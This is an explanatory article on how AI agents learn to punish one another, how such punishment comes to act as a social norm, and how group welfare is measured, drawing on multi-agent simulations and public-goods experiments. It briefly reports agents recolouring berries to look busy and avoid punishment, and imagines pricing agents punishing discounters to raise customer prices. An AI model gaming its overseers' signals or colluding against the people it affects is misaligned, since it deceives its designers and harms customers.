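# Learned punishment among AI agents and whether it serves the group's welfare

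## Norms, punishment and group welfare

AI agents that share an environment can learn to punish one another for certain behaviour. Once enough of them punish the same things, the punishment works much like a social norm among people. Human groups rely on norms to work together, and groups of AI agents can benefit in the same way. But the learning process does not guarantee that the agents will enforce good rules.

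A simulation by Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, shows how learned punishment can go wrong. The agents live in a field of berry patches, where they can eat, replant a patch in red, green or blue, and fire a beam at one another. One hit freezes the target for 25 time steps. A second hit soon afterwards removes the target for another 25 steps and deducts 10 points from its score. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so the group eats best if it settles on a single colour. Half of the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and the other half get twice as much from green. No agent gets extra reward from blue, yet some groups settled on it because some agents happened to plant blue early on and punish those who did not plant, and the rest learned to enforce the same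 pattern.

### The basic terms

An agent here is a program that observes its surroundings, acts on them and receives reward, a number that the designers attach to events such as eating a berry. In reinforcement learning, the agent starts out acting more or less at random and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to more reward. The berry eaters see only an image of the field. They have to learn from scratch what a berry is, how to aim the beam and what tends to get them hit, while all the others are learning too. A language-model agent instead uses a large language model, trained on text, to choose its actions, usually after reading a description of the situation.

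A sanction, or punishment, is an action by which one agent lowers another's reward in response to its behaviour, often at some loss to itself. Agents also zap rivals with the beam simply to reach a berry first, and those hits are not sanctions. A norm is a shared classification of behaviour as approved or disapproved, which sanctions keep in force. Planting red is wrong in a blue group only because the others punish it. Leibo and colleagues (2024) take the same view of human manners in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They hold that a behaviour would stop being inappropriate if people stopped treating it that way.

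A convention is one of several workable ways of behaving, which each member of a group follows because the others do. The standard example is driving on the right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention* (2007) uses it to explain that some conventions need no enforcement, because a driver who switches sides alone will crash. Driving on the right is therefore an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour that no agent gains by leaving alone.

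If the whole blue group switched to red, half of its members would gain and the others would lose nothing. But an agent that plants red alone barely changes how fast red berries grow, and the others zap it. An equilibrium can therefore be stable even when the group would do better in another. Leibo and colleagues point out that people can care which norm they have even if it is arbitrary. The group could have settled on a different one, and some or all of its members may wish it had.

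### Two problems that norms can solve

Planting takes time that an agent could spend eating. Each agent does best if it eats while the others plant, but if every agent leaves the planting to others, the field is ruined. This is called free riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit without helping to produce it. Sanctions can stop it by making free riding less rewarding than planting.

Even a group of willing workers has to agree on what to work at. If half of them plant red over green and the other half plant green over red, their work achieves nothing. Vinitsky and colleagues call this the start-up problem, and it is more severe in their second simulation, where agents eat apples that grow only if the group clears away more of one kind of pollution than the other. If it cleans both equally, no apples grow. Early in training, an agent shirks out of something like fear, since its work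 is wasted if too few others join in, but later, when most agents are working, the motive is greed.

Agreement is harder when agents prefer different options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two people who want to have dinner together but favour different restaurants. Whoever gets their favourite scores 2, the other scores 1, and both score 0 if they end up apart. Meeting at either restaurant is an equilibrium, but the payoffs are unequal. Red and green berries pose the same problem on a larger scale. A norm can settle the choice by making one option expected, and sometimes by tying the choice to a signal, so that the same side need not always give way. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) analyses traffic lights in this way. Each of two drivers at a crossing would rather go, but only if the other stops, and the light signals whose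 turn it is.

### The public goods game with punishment

Most of the experimental evidence on punishment, from people and increasingly from machines, comes from one game. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter, 2008) uses a version that has become a common reference point. Four players receive 20 tokens each. Each decides how many to put into a common pot, without seeing what the others do, and keeps the rest. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players. A contributed token therefore returns 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 to its giver, so a player who cares only about money keeps everything.

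Each player then sees what the others contributed and can assign each of them 0 to 10 punishment points. Each point takes 1 token from the punisher and 3 from the target. Punishment is anonymous. The same four people play ten rounds.

In a round where three players contribute all 20 of their tokens and the fourth contributes nothing, the pot holds 60 tokens and pays each player 24. The contributors finish with 24 each, and the free rider, who also kept 20, has 44. Had the free rider contributed everything too, all four would have earned 32. The free rider therefore gained 12 tokens by not contributing, and punishment must take away more than that to make free riding unprofitable. If each contributor assigns 2 points, the free rider loses 18 tokens and finishes with 26.

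| One round | Each contributor | Free rider | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four contribute | 32 | – | 128 |
| Nobody contributes | – | 20 | 80 |
| One free rider, no punishment | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| One free rider, 2 points from each contributor | 22 | 26 | 92 |

Punishment left the group 24 tokens poorer in that round, so any benefit to the group has to come from later rounds. If the free rider contributes from then on, the group earns 12 more tokens per round than before and recovers the loss after two rounds. The group does not recover the loss if the free rider keeps refusing to contribute or the game ends first.

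Punishers are also tempted to leave the punishing to others, which is called second-order free riding. A contributor who does this keeps 24 tokens instead of 22. The other two contributors then take only 12 tokens from the free rider, who finishes with 32. Contributing would have earned the same amount, so the punishment no longer makes free riding the worse choice.

The rules also let players punish someone who gave as much as they did or more, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran the same game with the Qwen 2.5 family of language models. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) includes a prompt for the game that sets the same payoffs and tells the model to maximise its own score.

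### Four kinds of norm

A beneficial norm leaves the group better off than it would be without the norm. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, built one into a simulated world with many types of berry, one of them poisonous. Eating the poisonous berry has no visible effect for 100 time steps, after which every further berry yields 1 point instead of 4. The delay makes it very hard for a learning agent to work out which berry caused the loss. A taboo solves this by adding a quick penalty: an agent that eats the poisonous berry appears to the others in a different colour, and they earn a reward for hitting it with their beam. The designers fixed which berries were taboo, and the agents had only to learn to enforce the taboo and obey it.

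A silly rule is an enforced norm about behaviour that neither helps nor harms anyone directly. Köster and colleagues added one by extending the taboo, with the same penalties, to a harmless berry. An agent cannot tell the two taboos apart until it has connected the poison with its source. "Silly" describes the material effects of the behaviour, not how much people care about it. For example, Leibo and colleagues mention religious dissenters who accepted persecution over whether to cross themselves with two fingers or three.

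A harmful norm leaves the group, or some of those it affects, worse off than an available alternative. In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017) produced such a norm by lowering the return in the public goods game, so that each token in the pot paid only 0.2 to each of four players. Every token contributed then lost a fifth of its value, so the group did best if nobody contributed. Players still punished low contributors, and mostly said they did so for fairness or to raise contributions. Average contributions were 3.4 units a round with punishment and 0.7 without it, and players who could punish earned 10.8 units less over the experiment than those who could not.

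An exclusionary norm is a norm that harms a particular class of agents or people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Social Norms* (2011) uses the example of discriminatory norms against women and minorities to argue against the idea that norms exist because they serve society.

The definition of a harmful norm is imprecise. A red norm leaves agents that like green worse off than a green norm would, and a green norm does the same to agents that like red, so on a strict reading both are harmful. To distinguish between them, the definition must specify how to weigh one agent's loss against another's gain.

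### Measuring group welfare

The simplest measure is total reward, which researchers who work with learning agents often call the collective return. Pérolat, Leibo and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, used it alongside several other measures, on the grounds that no single number can adequately track a group whose members have partly opposed interests. One of the others was equality:

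E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

Here Rᵢ is the reward of agent i over an episode and N is the number of agents. The fraction is the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality. E is 1 when all agents earn the same and close to 0 when one agent in a large group earns everything. The formula is not meaningful when total reward is zero or negative, which is a problem in this field because heavy punishment can reduce it that far.

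Two other ways to judge a group's welfare come from economics and philosophy. One considers only the reward of the worst-off member. The other, a Pareto comparison, counts an outcome as better only if somebody gains and nobody loses.

These measures can disagree even in a small group. Suppose four agents share forty berries, and a berry is worth 2 points to an agent that likes its colour and 1 point otherwise, ignoring the cost of punishment. Two agents like red and two like green. Everyone eats ten berries under a blue norm, and also under a red norm with shared planting. Under a lopsided red norm, the agents that like green are punished unless they do all the planting, so they eat five berries each while the other two eat fifteen each.

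| Norm | Each red-lover | Each green-lover | Total | Worst-off | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 10 | 10 | 40 | 10 | 1.00 |
| Red, shared planting | 20 | 10 | 60 | 10 | 0.83 |
| Red, green-lovers plant | 30 | 5 | 70 | 5 | 0.64 |

The lopsided norm has the highest total reward, although it is plainly exclusionary. It ranks last when norms are judged by their worst-off member, and the other two tie. The blue norm scores perfectly on equality, even though the group could move from it to shared red without making anyone worse off. The Pareto comparison correctly ranks shared red above blue, but it cannot rank the lopsided norm against either, because moving to or from that norm always makes someone worse off. The same is true of the options in most real disputes about norms, so the Pareto comparison will not settle many of them.

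Any measure of group welfare has to include the losses from enforcement. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) counts both what the punisher pays and what the target pays as losses, because nobody receives the money. Counting only contributions would miss these losses, so Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, scored groups on a scale where 0 is what they earn if nobody contributes and 1 is what they earn if everybody does. On that scale, the worked round above scores 0.75 before the punishment and 0.25 after it. Across their first set of experiments, the option to punish raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had, but the average score fell from 0.71 to 0.63.

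### Whose welfare counts

All of these measures also depend on which agents are counted, and changing that group can change the result. In the world with the poisonous berry, an agent that hits a taboo-breaker loses 20 points and receives 35, a net gain of 15. The target loses 35, so the two together lose 20.

Even the total reward of every agent in a system leaves out the people those agents affect. For example, pricing programs working for different shops could learn to punish any program that offers a discount. This norm could raise every program's reward while customers paid higher prices. The same problem arises in the setting Vinitsky and colleagues have in mind, where self-driving cars from rival companies share the road with human drivers. People don't provide a continuous measure of their welfare as the cars do with their rewards, so the cars' collective return leaves people out.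 If the cars learned to honk at any driver who slowed down for a pedestrian, they might all arrive sooner, and their total reward would rise without accounting for the danger to pedestrians.

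## Why punishment can hold almost any behaviour in place

A norm like honking at careful drivers could last even if every car's owner came to dislike it. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson explained why in their 1992 paper *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*. If agents punish those who break a rule, and also punish those who fail to punish, the rule can survive whether or not it benefits anyone.

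### Boyd and Richerson's strategies

In their model, the members of a group repeatedly choose whether to cooperate, which costs them something, or to defect. They can then pay to punish one another. Strategies that earn more become more common over time. Four strategies are enough to follow the argument:

- An easy-going cooperator always cooperates and never punishes.
- A reluctant cooperator defects until somebody punishes it, and cooperates from then on. It never punishes.
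- A cooperator-punisher always cooperates and punishes defectors.
- A moralist always cooperates. It punishes defectors, agents that fail to punish defectors, and agents that fail to punish those non-punishers.

A cooperator-punisher surrounded by reluctant cooperators gives up some of its own payoff to make them cooperate, then shares in what they produce. If the group stays together long enough, even a single punisher can gain more than it loses. But Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, point out that such punishment never becomes more than modestly common. Easy-going cooperators, who cooperate but do not punish, get the same benefits without the loss, so they earn more than the punishers and displace them. Once these second-order free riders are numerous, the reluctant cooperators can defect without being punished.

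Moralists remove the easy-going cooperators' advantage by punishing them too. This also allows punishment to enforce useless rules. A lone cooperator-punisher gains from punishing only if the target's reform benefits it, so it cannot profit from enforcing a useless rule. A moralist among moralists, however, punishes to avoid being punished itself, and that incentive is the same for any rule.

### A useless rule among ten agents

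Suppose ten agents follow a rule that they must walk once around a field before eating. Each agent loses 2 points a round by walking, and the walk has no other effect. If one agent skips it, the other nine each fine it 0.5 points. That agent loses 4.5 points instead of 2, so it would do better to obey.

An agent loses 0.2 points when it fines another, but the others fine it 4.5 points if it fails to punish, because they treat that as an offence too. Each agent therefore walks and is ready to punish. The group loses 20 points a round, and no agent can do better by stopping alone, although each of the ten would gain 2 points a round if they all stopped together.

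As long as nobody breaks the rule, nobody has to impose fines, so the agents lose no points to punishment. When one agent skips the walk, the other nine together lose 18 points by walking and 1.8 by punishing, and the offender loses 4.5, for a total of 24.3 that round.

The same fines would hold a very different rule in place. The table below compares three rules, and an agent loses 2 points by obeying any of them. When the others obey, each agent gains 5 points under the useful rule and loses 3 under the harmful one.

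| Rule | Each agent's score if all obey | Score of an agent that disobeys alone | Each agent's score if nobody obeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Useless | −2 | −4.5 | 0 |
| Harmful | −5 | −7.5 | 0 |

An agent that disobeys alone loses 2.5 points in all three cases. The rule's effect on the group changes every agent's score by the same amount whether or not that agent obeys, so it does not change how much an agent loses by disobeying.

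Henrich and Boyd derive a more general condition. Obeying pays if

N × p × (1 − e) × F > C

Here N is the size of the group, p is the share of its members who punish, e is the chance that a member fails by mistake to do what it intended, F is the fine from each punisher and C is the cost of obeying. The model also includes B, the benefit each act of cooperation brings to the group, but B cancels out except for the small share of its own contribution that an agent gets back. That share slightly offsets C when the rule is useful, but is negligible in a large group.

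The condition covers only whether agents obey, and it assumes that others will punish those who don't. Agents keep punishing because they would be punished themselves if they stopped. In the ten-agent group, this threat is far larger than it needs to be, since an agent that doesn't punish saves 0.2 but loses 4.5.

Harmful norms can also be stable in models where agents can switch to more rewarding norms. In *The Puzzle of Prosociality*, Gintis (2001) combined such switching with other ways of acquiring norms and found that norms that lower both individual and group payoffs can persist.

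### The folk theorem

Game theorists had a related result before Boyd and Richerson, called the folk theorem because it circulated among them before anyone published it. Under this theorem, if the same players keep meeting and care enough about the future, almost any pattern of behaviour can be an equilibrium, as long as the players make sure that anyone who departs from it ends up worse off later.

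A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff that the other players can force on it when it responds as well as it can. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a player gives to the next round relative to the current one. The precise version of the theorem is that, for any achievable set of average payoffs that gives every player more than its minimax payoff, some equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game produces those payoffs, provided δ is close enough to 1.

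A threat of punishment is weak if nobody would carry it out. In 1986 the economists Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved a version of the folk theorem in which players are willing to carry out the punishment when the time comes. With three or more players, their proof requires that each player's payoff can vary somewhat independently of the others', so that the group can reward those who punish.

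The public goods game from the previous section shows how patient players have to be. Everyone earns 32 tokens a round if all four contribute everything, a lone free rider earns 44, and everyone earns 20 if nobody contributes. Suppose the players contribute until somebody fails to, and then never contribute again. A free rider gains 12 tokens once and loses 12 in every later round. Contributing is the better choice if

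32 / (1 − δ) ≥ 44 + 20δ / (1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. If δ is the chance that another round follows, the threat works as long as that chance is at least one half.

The standard theorem also assumes that players see what the others did. Extensions cover some games with imperfect information, but players then need signals good enough to distinguish a departure from bad luck. In this game, cooperation among selfish players also fails if everyone knows which round is last. They would not contribute in that round, so they have nothing to lose by not contributing in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

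The players in that example need no separate punishment because they can stop contributing. But withdrawing cooperation can only sustain arrangements that people would be worse off without. In the ten-agent group, an agent that ignores the rule earns 0 if nobody can fine it, so a threat to stop walking around the field won't persuade it to accept −2. Fines lower the minimax payoff to −4.5 or below, which brings −2 within the theorem's range. A useless or harmful norm is therefore enforceable here because agents can fine each other.

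The theorem does not predict that such a norm will arise. The group is also in equilibrium if nobody walks around the field, or if it settles into one of many patterns in between. Which equilibrium it reaches depends on factors outside the theorem, such as where the group starts and how its members learn. The theorem also considers only one player deviating at a time, so it does not rule out all ten agents agreeing to stop.

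### People enforcing a wasteful norm

Abbink and colleagues designed their game with wasteful contributions to test this argument. They divided 232 students in Melbourne into groups of four for 20 rounds. Each player received 30 units a round and could contribute up to 20 of them. Contributing destroyed value in some groups, while in others each unit in the pot paid 0.25 to every player, so contributing only moved money from one player to the rest. Half of the groups could punish, and each point again cost the punisher 1 unit and the target 3.

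Punishment raised contributions in both versions. When contributions only moved money between players, the average rose from 1.6 to 5.6 units a round. Of the 116 players who could punish, 83 did so at least once. Players who gave more than their partners' average did most of the punishing, and those who gave less received most of it.

Where contributions destroyed value, the option to punish cost groups 10.8 units per player, but this figure appears to leave out the punishment itself. The extra contributions alone would have cost exactly that much: 2.7 units a round for 20 rounds, with a fifth of each unit lost. These groups also dealt out an average of 39 points of punishment over the first 19 rounds. If each point destroyed 4 units, the punishment cost roughly another 39 units per player. A few very punitive groups raised the average considerably, though, and the median was only 12 points.

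High contributors might have been punishing just to extract money from the others. To find out whether a norm was involved, Abbink and colleagues showed 115 participants the instructions of the value-destroying game and asked how appropriate each possible contribution was. Participants could earn an extra $10 by giving the most common answer, so they had a reason to report what others thought rather than their own opinion. More than half rated contributing nothing as very inappropriate, even though it was the best choice for the group.

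Some participants also saw the record of a real group's first 19 rounds. Among the 30 who saw groups with punishment, those who saw more of it judged zero contributions more harshly (the rank correlation was 0.67 in absolute value). Punishment may therefore support the belief that a behaviour is wrong as well as making the behaviour less rewarding, but the sample was small, and groups that punished heavily may have differed in other ways.

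The experiment shows that people will enforce a norm that makes them all poorer, but not that they can enforce it completely, since players still kept most of their money out of the pot. The punishment did not depend on moralists. The software gave players new labels every round, so nobody could target a particular non-punisher from one round to the next, and some people were willing to pay to punish without that threat. Abbink and colleagues suggest that these people were applying familiar ideas of fairness or generosity to a game where those ideas did not fit. A language model trained on human text may well have such ideas, but a reinforcement learner that starts from nothing does not.

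### Language-model agents with assigned strategies

In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) gave Boyd and Richerson's four strategies to language-model agents. Eight agents, all running on Meta's Llama 3 70B, agreed to split the bill and ate in groups of four at a simulated pub and café. Each could order a budget meal, which counted as cooperation, or a premium meal that the others helped to pay for. The agents then decided whom to scold, and moralists could afterwards scold those who had let an offence pass.

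The prompt told each agent which strategy to follow. After each meal, a formula decided whether the agent would switch to the strategy of another agent picked at random:

probability of switching = 1 / (1 + e^−(π_B − π_A))

Here π_A is the agent's own score, π_B is the other's, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72. An agent that is 2 points behind switches with probability 0.88, and one with an equal score switches with probability 0.5.

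The researchers ran six simulations of ten meals each, using two starting mixes of strategies and three settings for the punishment.

| Fine compared with the cost of punishing | Start: 3 moralists, 2 punishers, 2 reluctant, 1 easy-going | Start: 2 moralists, 2 punishers, 3 reluctant, 1 easy-going |
|---|---|---|
| Left to the language model | Reluctant cooperators take over | Reluctant cooperators take over |
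| 3 to 1 | Moralists and punishers remain | Moralists take over |
| 6 to 1 | Moralists take over | Moralists and punishers remain |

With fixed fines, the reluctant cooperators disappeared, as expected from Boyd and Richerson's model. The difference between the 3 to 1 and 6 to 1 runs probably means little. Each combination was run only once, and when all the remaining agents cooperate and punish, moralists and cooperator-punishers earn the same, so their numbers drift at random.

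These simulations show that a language model can carry out a punishment strategy described in words. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues report that the agents always ordered according to their strategy and were highly reliable in choosing whom to punish. But the researchers prompted the moralists to punish, and used a formula to spread whichever strategies scored well. The results therefore cannot show that language-model agents would start punishing on their own, or that they would choose to copy a punisher. When the model was free to set the size of the fines, enforcement failed within a few meals.

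The simulations also tested only whether punishment can sustain cooperation, not the "anything else" in Boyd and Richerson's title, because ordering the cheap meal helped everyone at the table. A version in which the agents had to order only green food, for example, would test "anything else" better. With the same fines and costs, the switching formula should again favour the moralists, so the interesting question would be whether the agents objected to the rule.

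### When enforcement breaks down

The ten-agent rule looks very secure only because every agent punishes and sees every breach. At least five agents must punish to make disobedience unprofitable, since four fines of 0.5 only equal the cost of obeying, which is 2. If six of the nine others stopped punishing, a rule-breaker would lose 1.5 and save 2. Even if all nine punish every breach they notice, they must notice more than 44% of breaches for the expected fine to exceed 2. False accusations weaken the incentive further, because an agent that may be fined anyway gains less by obeying.

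Mistakes also give second-order free riders an advantage. Suppose there is no penalty for failing to punish, and each agent forgets the walk in one round out of twenty. A punisher then spends an average of 9 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.09 points a round on fining the others, which a non-punisher saves. This advantage is small, but it lasts as long as agents keep making mistakes. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) conclude in *The evolution of altruistic punishment* that with such errors, defection is the only stable outcome in a single isolated group.

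Moralists solve this on paper, but someone has to punish those who don't punish the non-punishers, and so on without end. Henrich and Boyd doubt that people do this, and compare the endless series to a mathematical trick. Their alternative relies on conformity, a tendency to copy whatever most others do. The cost of punishing is small when breaches are rare, so a little conformity is enough to outweigh it. In their model, the weight on copying the majority rather than the successful has to exceed about

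e × K / F

where K is what it costs to impose a fine. For the ten agents this is 0.05 × 0.2 / 0.5, or 2%. Conformity would need a weight of more than 50% to sustain obedience without any punishment. Reinforcement learners have no tendency to conform unless their designers add one or they learn it, so this solution may not carry over to them.

In 1986, the political scientist Robert Axelrod tested whether punishing non-punishers would work without conformity. In his simulation, 20 agents had repeated chances to defect, which gained the defector 3 points and took 1 from each of the others. An agent that saw a defection could give up 2 points to take 9 from the defector. Each agent's boldness determined how readily it defected, and its vengefulness determined how often it punished. Successful agents left more copies of themselves. Axelrod concluded that ordinary punishment would not sustain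 a norm against defecting for long. He then added a "metanorm", under which agents also punished anyone they saw ignoring a defection, and the norm took hold in all five runs.

Those runs lasted 100 generations. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt the simulation and ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations. The norm was almost always in place after 100 generations, but it usually collapsed in the long run. When almost everyone obeys, the only remaining defections are ones that few agents are likely to see. An agent that ignores one of these is unlikely to be caught, so vengefulness is no longer an advantage and declines. Boldness then rises, and by the time defections become visible again, there may be too few punishers to stop them.

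Oddly, the norm became more stable when Galan and Izquierdo raised the reward for defecting from 3 points to 10, because more frequent defections exposed the agents that failed to punish. The norm collapsed quickly when they cut both the penalty for non-punishers and the points an agent lost by imposing it to a tenth, which they considered more realistic. People may grumble at a colleague who is late for a meeting, but they seldom grumble at those who didn't complain about it. Axelrod had also assumed that each agent was as ready to punish non-punishers as it was to punish defectors. Galan and Izquierdo think the norm would be unlikely to last without that link.

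Noise can make punishers less effective. In the public goods experiments of *The cost of noise*, players in noisy conditions punished low contributors less often and spent more on punishing people who had contributed more than the punishers had. Punishing these people costs the group money without making obedience more attractive.

An obvious remedy for second-order free riding is to reward the punishers. In the berry world with the poisonous fruit, agents received a net reward for hitting taboo-breakers. But Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, found that paying outsiders to punish made the people they punished contribute less to others. They argue that people learn less from punishment about what the group approves of when the punisher may just want the money. Simple learning agents don't think about motives, so rewarding punishers may work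 better with them, though it would support a bad rule as readily as a good one.

Missing punishers, hidden breaches and errors can bring down a useful rule as easily as a harmful one. The option to leave is different because it weakens harmful rules more than useful ones. If an agent could quit the ten-agent group and earn 0 elsewhere, no fine could make it stay for −2 a round, but it would stay if the group's rule left it with 3. The berry-eating agents, however, cannot leave their field.

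## How agents learn what to punish

Vinitsky and colleagues wanted agents to learn from one another what to punish, so their berry-eating agents start with no rule to enforce. Boyd and Richerson, by contrast, gave their moralists a rule, and Köster and colleagues fixed in advance which berries were taboo. Vinitsky and colleagues' 2021 design, the Classifier Norm Model, gives each agent a small reward for punishing what the rest of the group punishes, whether or not the punishment does anyone any good.

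### The Classifier Norm Model

The model starts with a public record of punishment. Whenever one agent has another within range of its beam, the record stores what the first agent could see and whether it fired. Holding fire counts as approval. Every agent receives the whole record, including encounters it did not witness. Vinitsky and colleagues imagine a similar system for self-driving cars, with a shared database of the occasions when one driver honked at another or could have. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) similarly describes human sanctions as signals to bystanders about what is acceptable.

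A single image of each encounter is enough because an agent's colour shows what it has recently done. An agent turns red after planting red, for example, and may turn grey after eating, so grey agents are mostly free riders.

Each agent uses the record to train a classifier, a neural network that takes in the image and outputs the probability that an agent in that position would fire. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss:

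L = −(1/M) Σ [z log Ψ(c) + (1 − z) log(1 − Ψ(c))]

The sum runs over the M encounters in the record, where c is what the agent saw, z is 1 if it fired and 0 if it did not, and Ψ(c) is the classifier's output. If the agent fired, an output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and an output of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30, so training moves the outputs towards what the group did.

Vinitsky and colleagues trained the classifier with equal total weight on examples of firing and of holding fire, however rare firing was. Its output is therefore above 0.5 for anything that agents fire at more often than average, even if they usually leave it alone. Suppose half of all encounters involve a grey agent and half a blue one, and agents fire at 3% of the grey ones and 1% of the blue ones. A well-trained classifier would output about 0.60 for grey and 0.33 for blue.

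The bonus, Ω, uses 0.5 as its threshold:

Ω = +α if the agent fires and Ψ ≥ 0.5

Ω = −β if the agent fires and Ψ < 0.5

Ω = 0 if the agent does not fire

In the berry game, α is 0.2 and β is 0.4, both small compared with the 1 or 2 points an agent gets from a berry. In the second game, where an apple is worth 1 point, α is 1 and β is 2. An agent loses nothing by not punishing, so these agents are not moralists. The bonus gives them a reason to punish even though non-punishers face no threat.

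A second network, the policy, chooses the agent's actions. It receives the classifier's prediction and the current image, and reinforcement learning trains it to maximise the reward from the game plus the bonus. It learns to enforce the norm because firing at the right targets earns the bonus, and to comply because it loses time and points when other agents' beams hit it. The classifier stops learning after 50 to 100 million time steps, while the policy keeps learning.

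### A bonus for agreement

The formula for Ω does not include berries, total reward or anyone's losses. If red and blue were swapped throughout the record, the agents would earn the same bonuses for enforcing the opposite rule. A group that began by firing at planters and sparing free riders would also earn bonuses for continuing to do so. The group would have little to eat if the field were ruined, but no single agent could do much about that by holding fire.

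Designers can add a term for welfare. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (2024) describes agents with an ethics module based on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of judging social arrangements by how they treat the worst-off. The Classifier Norm Model has no such module, so it benefits the group only where agreement itself is useful.

Agreement is useful in both games Vinitsky and colleagues chose. In Allelopathic Harvest, the berry game, a field of one colour grows berries three times as fast as a field split evenly among three colours. In Clean Up with Startup Problem, the apple game, agents do well by concentrating on one kind of pollution, whichever it is. But in the public goods game where contributions destroyed value, a bonus for agreement could have made the players poorer.

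### What improved

Vinitsky and colleagues ran the berry game 20 times, with 16 agents in each run, and the apple game 10 times. For comparison, they ran both games with agents that had the same beam but earned no bonus. With the bonus, the most common berry colour filled more than half the field on average, and the collective return rose even after subtracting the losses of agents hit by the beam. In the apple game, the agents concentrated more on one kind of pollution and again earned more. The collective return excludes the bonus, so these gains did not come from points awarded for firing.

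The agents also didn't gain by firing less. The total number of hits stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the apple game, so the improvement must have come from a change in how they used the beam. Vinitsky and colleagues compared how likely agents of different colours were to be hit in the berry game. The bonus made grey agents more likely to be hit than agents of the dominant colour, which taught agents to plant. Agents of the second most common colour also became more likely to be hit than those of the dominant one, so agents learned which colour to plant.

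However, an agent's colour is only a rough guide to its contribution, and agents in an early version of the game learned to exploit this. Once a single colour filled most of the field, there was little left to replant, so agents that had done their share turned grey when they ate and looked like free riders. To avoid being punished for this, they rapidly recoloured berries to look busy. Vinitsky and colleagues stopped the behaviour by making agents less likely to turn grey as the field became more uniform.

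### How groups settled on blue berries

Early in training, agents fire mostly at random, but by chance they hit some kinds of agent slightly more than others. The classifier learns this difference, and the bonus then encourages everyone to fire at the same targets, which strengthens the pattern in the record. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect. In the example with grey and blue agents, a group that fired at 3% of grey agents would start earning a bonus for every grey agent it hit.

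Agents may at first choose targets for reasons unrelated to any norm. The classifier quickly became accurate from single images, which suggests that the initial pattern was simple, such as firing at a rival for a nearby berry. Agents that have just eaten are often grey and close to berries, so a group might begin by fighting over food and end up punishing free riders.

The same effect explains why blue berries, which no agent preferred, came to dominate the field in some of the 20 runs. When early punishment happened to spare blue agents, the classifier learned to label them as approved, and planting blue became the safest choice for everyone. The group still gets more from a blue field than from an evenly mixed one. Returns varied widely from run to run. Some of the blue fields later drifted slightly, possibly because no agent preferred blue.

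Vinitsky and colleagues warn that in some games their model might select only harmful or deeply unfair norms. They regard this as an advantage for simulating human societies, which have many bad norms, but it would be a serious fault in a system that controls traffic. They also point out that maintaining any norm takes effort that may not always be worthwhile.

### Changing parts of the model

Vinitsky and colleagues tested which parts of the model mattered by altering one at a time in the apple game and running each version ten times. When the classifier kept learning throughout, the collective return rose sharply and then fell. One possible reason for the fall is that agents stopped free riding before their punishment became accurate, so the record contained many hits on cooperative agents and the classifier learned to recommend more of them. Another is that once free riding had disappeared,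 the classifier had no new examples of it and stopped predicting that the group would punish it. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

Freezing the classifier avoids both problems, but it also stops each agent from updating its idea of what the group disapproves of. If the group settled on a bad rule before the freeze, later experience cannot change the classifier's predictions.

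In another version, each agent learned only from the punishments it saw firsthand. These agents still earned more than agents without a bonus, but less than agents with the full public record, perhaps because they had fewer examples.

The third change set both α and β to 0.9, which reduced the collective return slightly. An agent now lost less by firing at a blameless rival than an apple was worth, so it could profit from firing if that got it an extra apple. The model evidently does not depend on the exact original values, although a single alternative setting is weak evidence for this.

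### Learning from reward alone

Reinforcement learners may never learn to punish without a bonus for doing so. In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) studied groups of five agents playing the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player earns more by defecting but both earn more if both cooperate. After each round, agents could punish their own partner (direct punishment), a player in another pair (third-party punishment), or both, depending on the experiment. The environment, rather than the agents, defined punishing a defector as just, and it repaid the punisher some or all of what it had spent.

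| Punishment | Effect on punisher | Effect on target | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of a defector, partly repaid | −3 | −3 | −6 |
| Of a defector, more than repaid | +2 | −3 | −1 |
| Of a cooperator | −10 | −3 | −13 |

When agents lost 3 points overall for punishing a defector, no population learned to punish and every population ended up defecting. Punishing defectors improved an agent's reputation, and in some experiments agents could choose partners by reputation, but this was not enough to make punishment worthwhile. When agents gained 2 points for punishing a defector, every population learned to cooperate.

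Third-party punishment produced more cooperation than direct punishment but less total reward, because agents continued to punish some cooperators, at a combined loss of 13 points each time. Populations with both kinds of punishment cooperated the most and received the least reward. Agents in these experiments punished because the environment rewarded them for it, so the benefit to the group depended on what the designers chose to reward.

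### Inferring rules from behaviour

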